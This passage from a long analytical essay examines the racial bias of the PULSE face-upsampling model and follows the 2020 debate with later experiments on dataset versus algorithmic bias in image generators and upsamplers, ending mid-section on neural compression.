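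The team was otherwise frank in the card. They warned that "issues of bias in this field may go unnoticed" because the accepted benchmark for face upsampling, CelebA HQ, consisted mostly of white faces. They recommended FairFace for future evaluations and said that an ideal dataset would also label skin type, camera and lighting.

The strangest entry was the intended use, where the team wrote that the face version of PULSE was meant "purely as an art project seeing fun pictures of imaginary people". A few weeks earlier, in the university's announcement in Duke Today, the team had presented faces as a proof of concept for a technique that might serve medicine and astronomy, with no mention of art. The restriction looks like a response to the controversy, although the team had said from the start that PULSE could not identify people.

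Restricting PULSE to art makes a wrong identity matter less, because someone using it for fun is not trying to catch a criminal. But the Obama picture came from a casual experiment much like those the card allows, and a Black or Indian user who runs a pixelated selfie through PULSE for fun is still more likely than a white user to get back a face of another race.

The team overcorrected when it wrote that PULSE demonstrates that face recognition from low-resolution images is impossible. It argued that many different faces shrink to the same pixels. This rules out identifying an unknown face from the pixels alone, but someone could still shrink photographs of known people and see which comes closest. People recognised the pixelated Obama in much the same way.

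### Offert's case against upsampling faces at all

Fabian Offert thought the project had a more basic flaw than its racial skew. In Zentralwerkstatt he argued that sharpening faces too degraded to recognise has no real-world use, because the added detail is partly hallucinated. He allowed that video games and films might be exceptions, where nobody needs the true face.

Offert's argument is strong for inputs of 16 by 16 pixels. The output can't be trusted to show what a particular person looks like, and a user who just wants a realistic face could get one from StyleGAN without a pixelated photograph. The remaining use is entertainment, which is roughly what the Duke team later wrote in its model card. The argument weakens as the input improves, because a slightly blurred family photograph is compatible with a much narrower range of faces. Offert limited his claim to unrecognisable images.

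He expected the police to use PULSE eventually despite the disclaimers, and cited COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The Verge also remarked that serious technical flaws had not stopped police from adopting technology before. *The Batch*, in its item on PULSE, noted that Detroit police had arrested a Black man for theft in January 2020 after a face-recognition system misidentified him. An officer who ran a blurry still through PULSE and searched for the resulting face would be looking for someone who didn't exist, and might find an innocent person who resembled that face. But COMPAS's makers sold it for use in the justice system, whereas the Duke team had warned against using PULSE to identify anyone. The comparison is therefore good evidence that officials will rely on imperfect software, but much weaker evidence that they will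 ignore an explicit warning.

Offert also asked why the team had used faces. If the technique could sharpen almost anything, he argued, the researchers could have demonstrated it on something harmless, such as vacuum cleaners. He acknowledged that faces are plentiful, easy to align and impressive when they look real, but thought the responsibility that came with using them outweighed these advantages.

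Offert's suggestion was practical, since Nvidia had also released versions of StyleGAN for cars, cats and bedrooms, and PULSE's search would work with any of them. But the team would have lost its comparison with earlier programs, which had been built for faces. Human raters are also very good at noticing flaws in faces, which made the quality test demanding. And if the team had published on cars, someone else could have applied the code to faces soon afterwards, with the same generator and no model card. Offert's advice had some value because it would have kept Duke from promoting a face tool, but it would have done little to keep one from appearing.

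### Was testing the researchers' job?

On 21 June LeCun had suggested that bias was a matter "not so much" for machine-learning researchers as for engineers, since it does far more damage in a deployed product than in an academic paper. His claim about damage is hard to dispute, because a flawed program that screens job applicants can hurt thousands of people, and most papers are never turned into products. But the amount of damage at each stage doesn't determine who can best prevent it.

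Several replies collected in The Gradient argued that researchers share responsibility for bias. Alex Polozov wrote that researchers often design models without considering whether they amplify bias, and then release them for others to use as they see fit. Hector Palacios argued that engineers get their methods from researchers, who should therefore at least show how biased those methods are. Michael Rovatsos compared the situation to CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, and wrote that people did not leave the problem to refrigerator manufacturers when scientists discovered the harm.

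Birna van Riemsdijk quoted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. Under the code, an essential aim of all computing professionals is to "minimize negative consequences of computing". This covers researchers as well as engineers, so neither can treat bias as somebody else's problem, though LeCun had not quite said they could. Researchers could share the aim of reducing harm and still do only a little checking, with product teams doing a lot, so the quotation doesn't settle how much testing a conference paper needs.

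Deborah Raji told The Verge that, given "the basic existence of people of color", failing to test for this situation was astounding negligence and probably reflected a lack of diversity among the people who get to build such systems. "People of color are not outliers," she said. She also found it hard to believe that the head of an industrial laboratory, whose research regularly feeds into products, would not acknowledge that research sets norms for engineers.

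LeCun replied that he had "absolutely never, ever said or even hinted" that research played no role in setting norms, and mentioned that he had helped set up groups on fairness and safety inside and outside Facebook, including the Partnership on AI. He was right that his tweet did not deny research a role. But in it he told researchers that they were not the ones who most needed to worry, and readers could fairly take that as permission to leave the checking until later.

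His division of labour fits PULSE poorly. It leaves checking for bias mainly to the people who prepare a product for release, but no product engineer was involved with PULSE, so nobody would have had that job. Researchers at Nvidia trained the generator, researchers at Duke built the search, and a programmer with no connection to either group put it in a browser for anyone to use. Duke's own announcement had already invited the public to upload pictures to a university website.

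Some people defended the use of flawed data. A Twitter user called Lux found LeCun's comment "totally non-controversial", arguing that researchers have to use the same biased datasets as their predecessors to compare results. As long as they noted the bias, Lux wrote, they couldn't be responsible for everything that others later did with their work. A Reddit user added that collecting data is hard and expensive, and that research would suffer if every team had to gather its own. This user proposed a label for such models, saying that they were trained on a convenience sample and should be used at one's own risk.

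Shared benchmarks are useful for the reason Lux gave, and the Duke team needed CelebA HQ to show that PULSE beat its rivals. But the team could also have run a second, smaller check on other faces, as it did in June. It didn't have to collect any photographs, because FairFace had been available since 2019. The March paper also failed to meet Lux's own condition, because it did not mention that its test faces were nearly all white.

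Another Reddit user listed three things researchers could do without spending money: give under-represented groups more weight in training and compare different weightings, measure and report their algorithm's biases, and explain what would have to change before anyone put it into production. The first did not apply to the Duke team, because it had not trained a model, but the team could easily have done the other two.

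Raji's charge is therefore fair about what was missing. The test would have taken little effort, the necessary photographs existed, and *Gender Shades* had made the risk well known two years earlier. The charge is too harsh if it implies that these authors were unusually careless, since other face-upsampling researchers used the same kind of benchmark in the same way, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. It would have been reasonable to expect the team to spend an afternoon testing PULSE on more varied faces and to add a sentence about the results, particularly before telling the public that it worked on any realistic face, but not to retrain StyleGAN or remove the bias before publishing.

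This judgement could depend on when the team tried PULSE on Menon's own photograph. Menon told The Register that he found the figures on StyleGAN's outputs after that trial, but the interview doesn't date it. If the trial came after the Obama picture, the team had failed to look for the problem. If it came before the code was public, the team had a warning and released the program without mentioning it. Damian's comment that a better test set would have exposed the problem suggests that the trial came after the picture.

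### What critics owed the authors

Someone who accuses a program of racial bias should check that the result isn't a fluke, and Robert Osazuwa Ness did so within a day. *The Batch* reported that he also tried Kamala Harris and other people who were not white, and that PULSE made some of the women look male as well. But nobody posted a proper control. PULSE gives everyone a stranger's face, so separating the racial skew from this general failure would have required running some white politicians too and counting how often each group changed race. One person could have done this in an evening with Malimonov's notebook.

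Critics might also have told the PULSE authors about the problem before publicizing it. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to *Gender Shades*, describes such a procedure. The companies audited in *Gender Shades* had received the results before the audit became public. The idea came from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually gives the maker a chance to respond before announcing it.

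The accounts in The Verge, The Register, Vice and The Gradient do not say whether anyone contacted the Duke team before the Obama picture appeared. There was little time to do so, because the picture appeared a day after Malimonov's notebook.

Advance notice would have had some value. The authors could have checked whether the white face generated from Obama's photo came from a failed search, and they could have had their FairFace test ready when the story broke, which might have prevented a week of guessing.

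Still, the case for notice is weaker here than in an audit or in computer security. Security researchers keep quiet at first because criminals could exploit the flaw, but the picture of a white Obama posed no such risk. *Gender Shades* made detailed claims about the companies' error rates, which the companies had good reason to check. Chicken3gg posted one picture from a public demo, with three emoji. Expecting every user of a free program to write to its authors before sharing an odd result would be unreasonable, and would mostly silence the people the program serves badly. The duty to give notice is stronger for researchers and journalists who explain the cause or assign blame.

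The Duke team faced the same question as a critic when it traced the bias to StyleGAN. It wrote to Nvidia but published its suspicion without waiting for an answer. Waiting would not have protected anyone, since StyleGAN was already in wide use and Salminen's figures were public.

Kurenkov instead thought the demo's sudden fame showed that researchers should release interactive demos as well as source code, because demos let ordinary people find problems. This demo exposed the fault faster than peer review did. But people of colour discovered it by seeing themselves turned white, when the authors could have found it first with a few hours of computing.

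Menon and Damian had just graduated when their work became an international example of racist AI. They had some research experience, since all five PULSE authors had published together on upsampling in 2018, and Duke had credited them in its announcement. They had accepted praise for the work and could reasonably expect criticism of it. Most of the anger in June went to LeCun anyway. But words such as "negligence" weigh more heavily on people at the start of their careers, and critics who used them could have distinguished the students from Rudin, who led the team, and the reviewers who approved the paper, all of whom had more power to insist on a broader test.

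## Experiments that separated the data from the algorithm, 2020 to 2022

The Duke team had blamed StyleGAN without testing PULSE with another generator or testing another method with StyleGAN. Other researchers ran both tests within a year, though their cleanest comparison used images of cats and dogs. Researchers also checked how closely face generators reproduce the racial mix of their training photographs.

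### The racial mix of StyleGAN's faces and of FFHQ

The figures the Duke team quoted came from a sample of 10,000 generated faces. Salminen and colleagues reported in *Analyzing demographic bias in artificially generated facial pictures* (2020) that the sample was also skewed towards young people, especially white women.

The best available figures for FFHQ itself come from *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), by a Berkeley team that included Devin Guillory, one of LeCun's critics in June 2020. The team paid annotators to label a random 1,000 of the 70,000 photographs by race. If the labels are right, the sample puts the true share of Black faces between about 3% and 5%.

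In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, a newer version of StyleGAN that was also trained on FFHQ. They labelled the faces with FairFace's classifier.

| Faces counted | White | Black | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ photographs (Maluleke and colleagues) | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| StyleGAN faces (Salminen and colleagues) | 72.6% | 10.1% | 13.8% Asian, 3.4% Indian |
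| StyleGAN3 faces (Cuellar and colleagues) | 73% | 5% | 17% Asian, 5% Indian |

The teams probably drew the lines between races differently, which would explain why StyleGAN seemed to produce Black faces two and a half times as often as they appear in its training photographs. Taken literally, that result would be the opposite of mode collapse. Maluleke's annotators agreed with FairFace's own labels only 76% of the time when they labelled a sample of its photographs, though they seldom confused Black and white faces. To find out whether a generator distorts its data, researchers have to label the photographs and the generated faces in the same way.

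### Whether generators exaggerate the imbalance

In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Niharika Jain and colleagues trained image generators on 17,245 small headshots of professors at leading US engineering schools. Annotators judged that 24% of the photographs showed non-white skin, compared with 1.33% of the images from DCGAN, a simple early design, and 11.33% of those from ProGAN, the Nvidia design that preceded StyleGAN.

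These percentages come from small samples. DCGAN's 1.33% is two images out of 150. The 24% appears to come from only 50 photographs, so the true share could be from about 12% to 36%. DCGAN's collapse is too large to be due to chance, but ProGAN's could be much smaller than it looks.

Maluleke and colleagues found no such collapse in StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN. They trained it separately on three sets of 12,000 FairFace photographs, in which 80%, 50% or 20% of the faces were Black and the rest white. Annotators labelled 1,000 generated faces from each trained model. For all three models, and for one trained on FFHQ, the share of Black faces in the training photographs was within the margin of error of the share in the generated faces. That margin is about 3 percentage points or less for samples of this size, so a drop like ProGAN's would have been obvious.

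In *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, Shuhan Tan and colleagues ran classifiers on FFHQ photographs and on faces generated by StyleGAN2, and found a slightly smaller share of Black faces in the generated set. They scored each attribute by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split, so a higher score means a less even split. For Black against non-Black faces, the score rose from 0.576 in the photographs to 0.603 in the generated faces, and it rose for every other attribute they measured. The share of Black faces therefore fell by less than one percentage point, from about 2.5% to 1.8% if they used natural logarithms, or from about 8.6% to 7.9% if they used base-2 logarithms.

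Some of that difference may come from the classifier. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained generators on photographs of celebrities, then applied the same classifier to real and generated images. The average shift in how often an attribute appeared was as low as 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes, but never below 3.25 for attributes that lie on a spectrum. The classifier divides a spectrum at a threshold, and if many faces lie close to it, a slight change in all the images moves many of them across. Perceived race is probably more like a spectrum than a clear-cut attribute such as wearing a hat.

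Researchers also disagree about which kinds of generator are most faithful to their training data. Zhang and colleagues found larger shifts in BigGAN, a GAN, than in diffusion models, a newer type of generator that makes images by removing noise step by step. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) found the reverse for faces. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) studied the part of StyleGAN3 that scores whether a face is real. The scores correlated strongly with colour and brightness, and the training photographs did not fully explain the correlation. Training could plausibly add bias this way, though skewed scores do not prove that the generator's output changed.

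The evidence suggests that most of the racial skew in StyleGAN's generator came from FFHQ and that GAN training added little. This supports LeCun's diagnosis for the generator and is evidence against the mode collapse explanation, at least in its strong form.

### What truncation does

People who generate faces with StyleGAN often improve them with a technique called truncation, which moves each face's list of numbers towards the average list. At a truncation level of 1 nothing changes, and at 0 every output is the same average face. Levels in between produce fewer malformed faces but less variety.

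When Maluleke and colleagues applied truncation at 0.5 to the FFHQ generator, the share of Black faces in their sample fell from 4% to 0% and the share of white faces rose. With the generator trained on 80% Black faces, truncation made white faces rarer. They call this a symmetric algorithmic bias, because truncation further increases the share of whichever group is larger.

Developers still have an incentive to use truncation, because annotators in paired comparisons judged the faces truncated to 0.5 more realistic 58.7% of the time. Shown two real photographs, one of a Black person and one of a white person, annotators picked the white person's as the real one 55.2% of the time. Maluleke and colleagues could not tell whether this preference came from the annotators or from lower-quality photographs of Black people. The Duke team's main test relied on similar judgements of quality, so a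 white output might have earned PULSE a slightly higher score.

Truncation can't explain why PULSE produced a white face from Obama's photo, because PULSE searches on a sphere that keeps its latent vectors at their full distance from the centre. But truncation shows that favouring typical faces can remove a group that the generator is able to produce.

### Why the likeliest answer erases a minority

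Ajil Jalal and colleagues, mostly at the University of Texas at Austin, made the same point about upsampling in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, a 2021 conference paper prompted by the Obama picture. They argued that a program designed to be right as often as possible will produce results more skewed than its data.

Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs and 20% are cats. Suppose also that the blur is so bad that even the most cat-like picture is only twice as probable if the animal is a cat. Bayes' rule gives

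P(dog | y) = 0.8 × p(y | dog) / [0.8 × p(y | dog) + 0.2 × p(y | cat)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(y | dog), and writing r for the ratio p(y | cat) / p(y | dog), turns this into

P(dog | y) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2r)

Since r is never more than 2, the probability of a dog is at least 0.8 / 1.2, or two thirds. A program that always chooses the likelier animal will therefore return a dog for every picture, even the most cat-like ones.

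The program can get every cat wrong and still make the fewest possible errors overall. Suppose that blurry pictures are either cat-like or dog-like, and that each species is twice as likely as the other to produce the kind that resembles it. Given 80 dogs and 20 cats, a program that always returns a dog gets 80 animals right and all 20 cats wrong. A program that draws the species at random, in proportion to its probability given the picture, gets about five cats right but turns about 15 dogs into cats. It gets only about 70 animals right, which is ten more errors overall.

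For faces, the threshold depends on the ratio of white to Black faces, which is about 7.2 to 1 for StyleGAN. A program that always chose the more likely group would return a Black face only if the pixels favoured one by more than that ratio, and would otherwise return a white face every time. With the proportions that Maluleke's annotators found in FFHQ, the pixels would have to favour a Black face by more than 17 to 1.

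PULSE only approximates this rule. Its random starts could in principle make it behave more like the random draw, so Jalal and colleagues had to test it.

### Two methods on the same cats and dogs

The alternative they tested was posterior sampling, which makes such random draws. They carried it out with a procedure called Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

x ← x + γ ∇log p(x | y) + √(2γ) ξ

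Here γ is a small step size, and the gradient ∇log p(x | y) points towards images that are more probable given the input y. The last term, ξ, is random noise drawn anew at each step, which keeps the procedure from climbing to the nearest peak in probability and staying there. After enough steps, the procedure produces each kind of image roughly in proportion to its probability.

Jalal and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on animal portraits, of which 20% were cats and 80% dogs, and ran both methods on that same generator. Their test pictures, 125 cats and 500 dogs, had the same proportions. They shrank each picture to between 1 and 64 pixels, sharpened it with each method and used a classifier to count the animals that had changed species:

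| Input size | PULSE: cats wrong (of 125) | PULSE: dogs wrong (of 500) | Posterior sampling: cats wrong | Posterior sampling: dogs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 113 | 58 | 102 | 106 |
| 2 × 2 | 104 | 44 | 97 | 81 |
| 4 × 4 | 110 | 25 | 94 | 110 |
| 8 × 8 | 101 | 10 | 70 | 59 |

A single pixel contains almost no information about the species, so the top row shows how each method guesses. PULSE produced dogs for 89% of the pictures, about halfway between guessing each animal in proportion to its frequency (80%) and always choosing the more likely animal (100%).

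The larger inputs improved results for dogs far more than for cats. At 8 by 8, PULSE got 81% of the cats and 2% of the dogs wrong, and about 5% of its outputs were cats. Posterior sampling got 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs wrong, and 18% of its outputs were cats, close to their true share. PULSE still made fewer errors in total, 111 against 129, because methods that favour the majority often do.

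When Jalal and colleagues trained the generator on 80% cats, PULSE got 123 of 125 dogs wrong at 8 by 8 pixels but only one of 500 cats, so cats were not intrinsically harder to reconstruct. The training data determined which animal had the higher error rate, as LeCun had predicted with his Senegalese example. Posterior sampling with the same generator got 94 dogs and 71 cats wrong, so the error rate for the smaller group also depended on the algorithm.

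A test in the paper's appendix rules out another explanation, that the generator couldn't produce the missing animals. Jalal and colleagues drew 200 pictures from each generator, so every original was within its generator's range. They then shrank the pictures and used both methods to sharpen them again. The generator trained mostly on cats had made 47 dogs. From the 8 by 8 pixel versions, PULSE turned all 47 into cats, while posterior sampling got eight wrong. Of the 60 cats made by the generator trained mostly on dogs, PULSE got 48 wrong and posterior sampling 11.

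This is the best evidence that PULSE's method added a skew of its own, but it doesn't identify which part of the method was responsible. Posterior sampling differed from PULSE in more than its random noise. It ran for 1,500 steps, compared with the 100 the Duke team had used in its own tests, and it adjusted all of the generator's noise inputs, while PULSE adjusts only some. A longer search, or one that adjusted more inputs, might have reduced PULSE's skew as well.

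The same paper also supports rebalancing. With a generator trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a test set of 500 of each, PULSE got 160 cats and 179 dogs wrong from 8-by-8-pixel images. The error rate fell from 81% to 32% for cats and rose from 2% to 36% for dogs. LeCun's remedy would thus have removed nearly all the unfairness between the groups without changing the algorithm, though PULSE still reconstructed about a third of the animals as the wrong species. Posterior sampling made fewer errors on both, with 119 cats and 146 dogs wrong. PULSE's errors were less even when it started from a single pixel, with 319 cats and 183 dogs wrong.

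### Equal rates or equal proportions

Whether posterior sampling's result on the dog-heavy generator was fair depends on the definition. It got a similar number of cats and dogs wrong, but a cat was almost five times as likely as a dog to be one of them. Jalal and colleagues defined several notions of fairness for upsampling, writing x* for the true image, x̂ for the output and c for a group:

- *Representation demographic parity* requires equal success rates. P(x̂ ∈ c | x* ∈ c) must be the same for every group.
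- *Proportional representation* requires that the outputs have the same mix of groups as the people in the inputs, so P(x̂ ∈ c) = P(x* ∈ c).
- *Conditional proportional representation* requires this for each separate input. If 30% of the people who could have produced a given set of pixels are Black, the program must return a Black face for those pixels 30% of the time.

The first two conflict whenever one group makes up more than half of the people and the pixels can't always distinguish it from the others. Suppose a program processes photos of 80 white and 20 Black people and preserves the race of 90% of each group. Eight white people come out Black and two Black people come out white, so the outputs show 74 white and 26 Black faces. To keep the original proportions, the program must make equal numbers of errors in both directions. With eight each way, it gets the race of 10% of the white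 people and 40% of the Black people wrong.

Posterior sampling satisfies conditional proportional representation, and therefore proportional representation. It also makes errors between any two groups symmetric, so that as many Black people come out white as white people come out Black. Jalal and colleagues proved that it is the only method that satisfies the conditional version for every possible grouping of people. Because it works for every grouping, the developer doesn't need race labels or a list of races defined in advance.

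Whether success rates are equal depends on how people are grouped. Suppose a program keeps 90% of white people white, 90% of South Asians South Asian and 90% of East Asians East Asian. If some of its errors turn South Asians into East Asians, those people still come out Asian, so the success rate for Asians as a whole is above 90% and higher than the rate for white people. By this measure, the program is fair only when South and East Asians are counted separately.

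A developer who has chosen the groups can get equal rates by reweighting them and then using posterior sampling. With two groups, each gets a weight of one half. This combines a better algorithm with the equal frequencies that LeCun recommended in June 2020, but the outputs are no longer proportional.

Jalal and colleagues acknowledged that their preferred notion treats individuals equally and so leaves a minority with the higher error rate, which critics may reject for groups with a history of oppression. The notion also ignores image quality. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024) raised a related objection in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*. They imagined a program that always tells cats from dogs and produces varied, realistic images of cats, but returns the same picture for every dog. This program passes all three tests, even though its output is useless for dogs.

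Ohayon and colleagues proposed comparing the whole range of a group's outputs with the range of its real images, and counting a program as fair if the gap is the same for every group. By this measure, even posterior sampling can treat one group much worse than another. They also proved that when shrinking makes two groups overlap more than they did at full size, no program can reproduce both perfectly. Their work gives a good reason not to rely on counts alone, but PULSE fails by any of these measures because it turned four cats in five into dogs.

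### From animals to human faces

The same paper's evidence on people is much weaker. Jalal and colleagues showed the pixelated Obama and four other faces, sharpened by both methods, and judged that posterior sampling preserved the features better. But for human faces they ran PULSE on StyleGAN2 and posterior sampling on NCSNv2, a different type of generator, so any difference between the pictures could come from the generator. Five chosen faces are also too few to establish a rate.

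They counted errors on 500 human faces by age and glasses, not race, and only for posterior sampling. The errors were roughly symmetric, with ten children without glasses coming out as adults without glasses and ten adults making the reverse change. But the error rates differed greatly between groups: five of the ten children with glasses came out in another category, compared with 19 of the 301 adults without glasses. In 2024, *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* became the first paper to compare the two methods across seven race groups.

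Tan and colleagues had meanwhile measured how often PULSE changed a person's race. They generated faces for each group with StyleGAN2, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and ran PULSE on them. A classifier then checked whether each attribute had survived:

| Group in the input | Share that PULSE changed |
|---|---|
| Black | 76.4% |
| Asian | 34.3% |
| White | 0.5% |
| With glasses | 89.8% |
| Without glasses | 0.3% |
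| Old | 29.5% |
| Young | 3.3% |
| Women | 7.8% |
| Men | 3.4% |

These figures confirm what people had inferred from a handful of tweets, though nearly a quarter of the Black faces stayed Black.

The imbalance is larger than StyleGAN's proportions alone would produce. In 1,000 faces with Salminen's racial mix, these rates would change the race of about 77 Black faces and 4 white ones. Posterior sampling would turn roughly equal numbers of white faces Black and Black faces white. Tan and colleagues concluded that PULSE tended to produce white people. If most of the 77 Black faces came out white, PULSE increased the skew for human faces much as it had for cats and dogs.

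This inference depends on the classifier, which Tan and colleagues admitted might be biased. If it tended to label doubtful faces as white, it would have overstated the change for Black faces and understated it for white ones. The test faces also came from StyleGAN2, while PULSE as released searches the older StyleGAN, which may not have been able to produce all of them. However, Tan's method discarded faces that the classifier did not assign to the intended group, so the inputs should have been clearer cases than ordinary photographs.

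Rarity alone does not seem to explain which features PULSE removed. By Tan's imbalance scores, glasses appear in roughly a fifth to a quarter of FFHQ's photographs, so they are much more common there than Black faces, yet PULSE removed glasses more often. Bayes' rule suggests that the outcome depends both on how rare a feature is and on how strongly the pixels favour it. Thin frames leave little trace in a 32 by 32 picture, whereas dark skin affects most of the face.

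## Upsampling models retrained on racially balanced faces, 2024 to 2026

Jalal and colleagues had shown with pictures of cats and dogs that the training data and the algorithm both affect an upsampler's errors. Mike Laszkiewicz and colleagues ran a similar experiment with human faces in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, presented at a conference in June 2024. They trained PULSE and four other upsamplers twice, once on mostly white faces and once on a racially balanced set. This is the closest thing to a test of LeCun's claim that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on photographs from Senegal.

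### Two training sets and five methods

The team needed photographs with race labels, which FFHQ lacks, so it used the racially balanced FairFace, whose training set has about 87,000 photographs. The team selected about 20,000 of these to match CelebA's racial proportions and called the result UnfairFace. More than 80% of its faces are labeled "White", and only 0.05% are labeled Southeast Asian, which would be about ten photographs.

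For the test, the team took 200 other photographs from each of FairFace's seven race groups, 1,400 in all, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. Each method then enlarged them to 128 by 128.

PULSE searched the outputs of a StyleGAN2 generator that the team had trained on one of the two sets. Pixel2Style2Pixel (pSp) used the same two generators, but replaced the search with an encoder, a second network that learns from pairs of small and large photographs to convert a small image directly into the list of numbers the generator takes as input. In 2022, Tanjim and colleagues proposed a variant called fair-pSp, which trains the encoder on a more even mix of groups and penalises it when a classifier can no longer recognise a person's group in the output. Training on a more even mix is close to the remedy LeCun recommended in 2020.

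The other two methods don't use StyleGAN. Posterior sampling, the random draw that Jalal and colleagues had tested against PULSE, ran on a generator called NCSNv2. Denoising diffusion restoration models (DDRM) start from random noise and remove it in about 20 steps, steering towards an image that matches the small one.

### How often each method changed a person's race

A race classifier labelled every output. The first two columns of figures below show the share of faces that came out as another race. The last two show how uneven the outputs were, where 0 means all seven groups appeared equally often.

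| Method | Race changed, skewed training | Race changed, balanced training | Largest gap, skewed training | Largest gap, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| DDRM | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| pSp | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| fair-pSp | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A program that ignored its input would get the race wrong about 86% of the time on this test, since one face in seven would match by chance. PULSE did better, even after skewed training, but its outputs still showed a different race for about 910 of the 1,400 people.

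Training on balanced photographs cut DDRM's errors by almost half, but it lowered PULSE's error rate by only 6 percentage points. Posterior sampling improved by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Someone who had tested only DDRM would have concluded that LeCun was right and that the algorithm hardly mattered, while testing only PULSE would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion.

The comparison between PULSE and pSp is the most informative about PULSE's search because both used the same generator, StyleGAN2. After balanced training, PULSE changed the race of 59% of people and pSp 37%. Neither the photographs nor the generator can explain that difference, so it must come from how the two methods choose a face. pSp's encoder has an advantage over PULSE, which never uses the original photographs. During training, the encoder compares its outputs with the originals and can learn which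 features usually go with which pixels.

Fair-pSp gives a rough idea of how much a developer can achieve without new photographs. On the skewed set, its changes to the training procedure lowered pSp's error rate from 56% to 46%. Replacing the photographs alone lowered it to 37%, and doing both lowered it to 30%. The test may overstate fair-pSp's lead, because fair-pSp's training rewards faces that a race classifier can recognise, and a race classifier was also used to score the results.

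After skewed training, all five methods made few errors on white faces. Errors were most common for Indian and Southeast Asian faces, the two rarest groups in UnfairFace. With balanced training, the error rates of the seven groups were much closer.

The methods that preserved race best did not produce the best-looking pictures. Posterior sampling tended to make blurry images. On NIQE, the automatic measure of naturalness that the Duke team had used, it scored 5.45 after balanced training, compared with 3.80 for PULSE (lower is better).

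### Calculating the gap

Because the test set had equal numbers from each group, a fair method in the sense of proportional representation would give each group one seventh of the outputs, or about 0.143. Laszkiewicz and colleagues subtracted this from each group's actual share and reported the largest difference, ignoring its sign:

gap = max |share of group j − 1/7|

After skewed training, PULSE's gap was 0.29. Each group made up 0.143 of the people in the test, so no group could fall short of its share by more than that, and the 0.29 must be an excess. One group, almost certainly the white one, therefore made up about 43% of the outputs (0.143 + 0.29), about three times its share of the people in the test. For DDRM the figure was 55%. After balanced training, no group made up more than about 25% of PULSE's outputs or 20% of DDRM's.

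The team also measured how far the groups' error rates differed, and PULSE came last on both kinds of measure after balanced training.

None of the five methods passed a statistical test for exact fairness, even with balanced photographs. The test measures only whether the groups differ at all, and 1,400 faces are enough to detect fairly modest differences, so the sizes of the gaps are more useful than the pass-or-fail result.

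### Inputs with almost no sign of race

Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested what each method produces when the input contains little information. For each of seven races, they averaged all the test faces into a single blurred face and shrank it to 4 by 4 pixels. They ran every method 100 times on each input, except pSp and fair-pSp, which always return the same face for the same pixels.

When all three methods were trained on a set that was more than 80% white, PULSE's gap was 0.83, so about 97% of its 700 faces were white. The share was 94% for DDRM and 71% for posterior sampling, so PULSE and DDRM exaggerated the imbalance in the training set.

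After balanced training, PULSE produced no white faces. Almost all of its outputs were Southeast Asian or Latino, and one of those groups accounted for about 63%. The other two methods came close to an even spread, but still produced too few Black faces.

This is good evidence for one half of LeCun's claim, that the training data strongly influenced the race of the faces PULSE produced. With the search unchanged, new training photographs took the outputs from nearly all white faces to none. But balanced data did not give balanced results, since white people made up about a seventh of the FairFace photographs. The search is a more likely cause of this than the generator, because Maluleke and colleagues had found that a close relative of StyleGAN2 reproduces the racial mix of its training data quite faithfully.

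It is unclear why PULSE's outputs fell into those two groups. Averaging 200 faces produces middling colours, and faces with in-between skin tones may have been the easiest match. The inputs also carried a little racial information, since an average of 200 Black faces should be darker than an average of 200 white ones. That makes the result stranger, because PULSE never produced a white face, even from the average of the white faces.

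Laszkiewicz and colleagues adapted this test to pSp by adding random noise to the inputs. Balanced training made pSp's outputs less varied, with the largest group growing from about 57% to 69% of the faces. The team advised against relying on this version because they had no principled way to choose the amount of noise.

### Other explanations for the improvement

FairFace is more than four times the size of UnfairFace, so some of the benefit of balanced training may have come from having more photographs. The difference was greatest for the six racial groups underrepresented in UnfairFace, which mattered most to the test. UnfairFace has fewer than 4,000 photographs of these groups combined, whereas FairFace has about 12,000 of each. Training on a balanced set of 20,000 would have separated the effect of racial balance from that of size, but the team did not do this. The smaller set does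 not seem to have badly harmed the generator, since StyleGAN2 scored almost the same on a standard measure of realism after training on either set.

The race classifier is a larger concern because it is right only about 71% of the time on FairFace. The team reduced this problem by using only test photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. A perfect reconstruction would therefore have kept its label, but a slight blur might change the label of a borderline face from Latino to Middle Eastern, and the test counts that as heavily as a change from Black to white. Some of the remaining errors, about 30% for the better methods, may be of this kind.

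PULSE may also have been at a disadvantage because the team kept nearly all of the Duke code's default settings. Menon and colleagues had chosen those settings for a different StyleGAN, which produced images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the team acknowledged that the settings might not suit the new models. The team had to retrain everything because models trained on FFHQ or CelebA performed poorly on FairFace's looser crops and varied camera angles. The results therefore apply to PULSE's method, and the exact percentages might not hold for the program that people used in June 2020.

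Race labels also don't cover everything that makes a person recognisable. Training on FairFace, which is balanced by race but not by clothing, still left headscarves blurred or distorted.

### Balanced data and compressed faces

Like upsamplers, neural compression programs have to fill in missing detail, because they encode an image in very few bits and then rebuild it. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine of them on faces of 64 by 64 pixels. At the lowest rate, about 0.02 bits per pixel, a whole face is stored in about 82 bits, roughly enough for ten letters of text.

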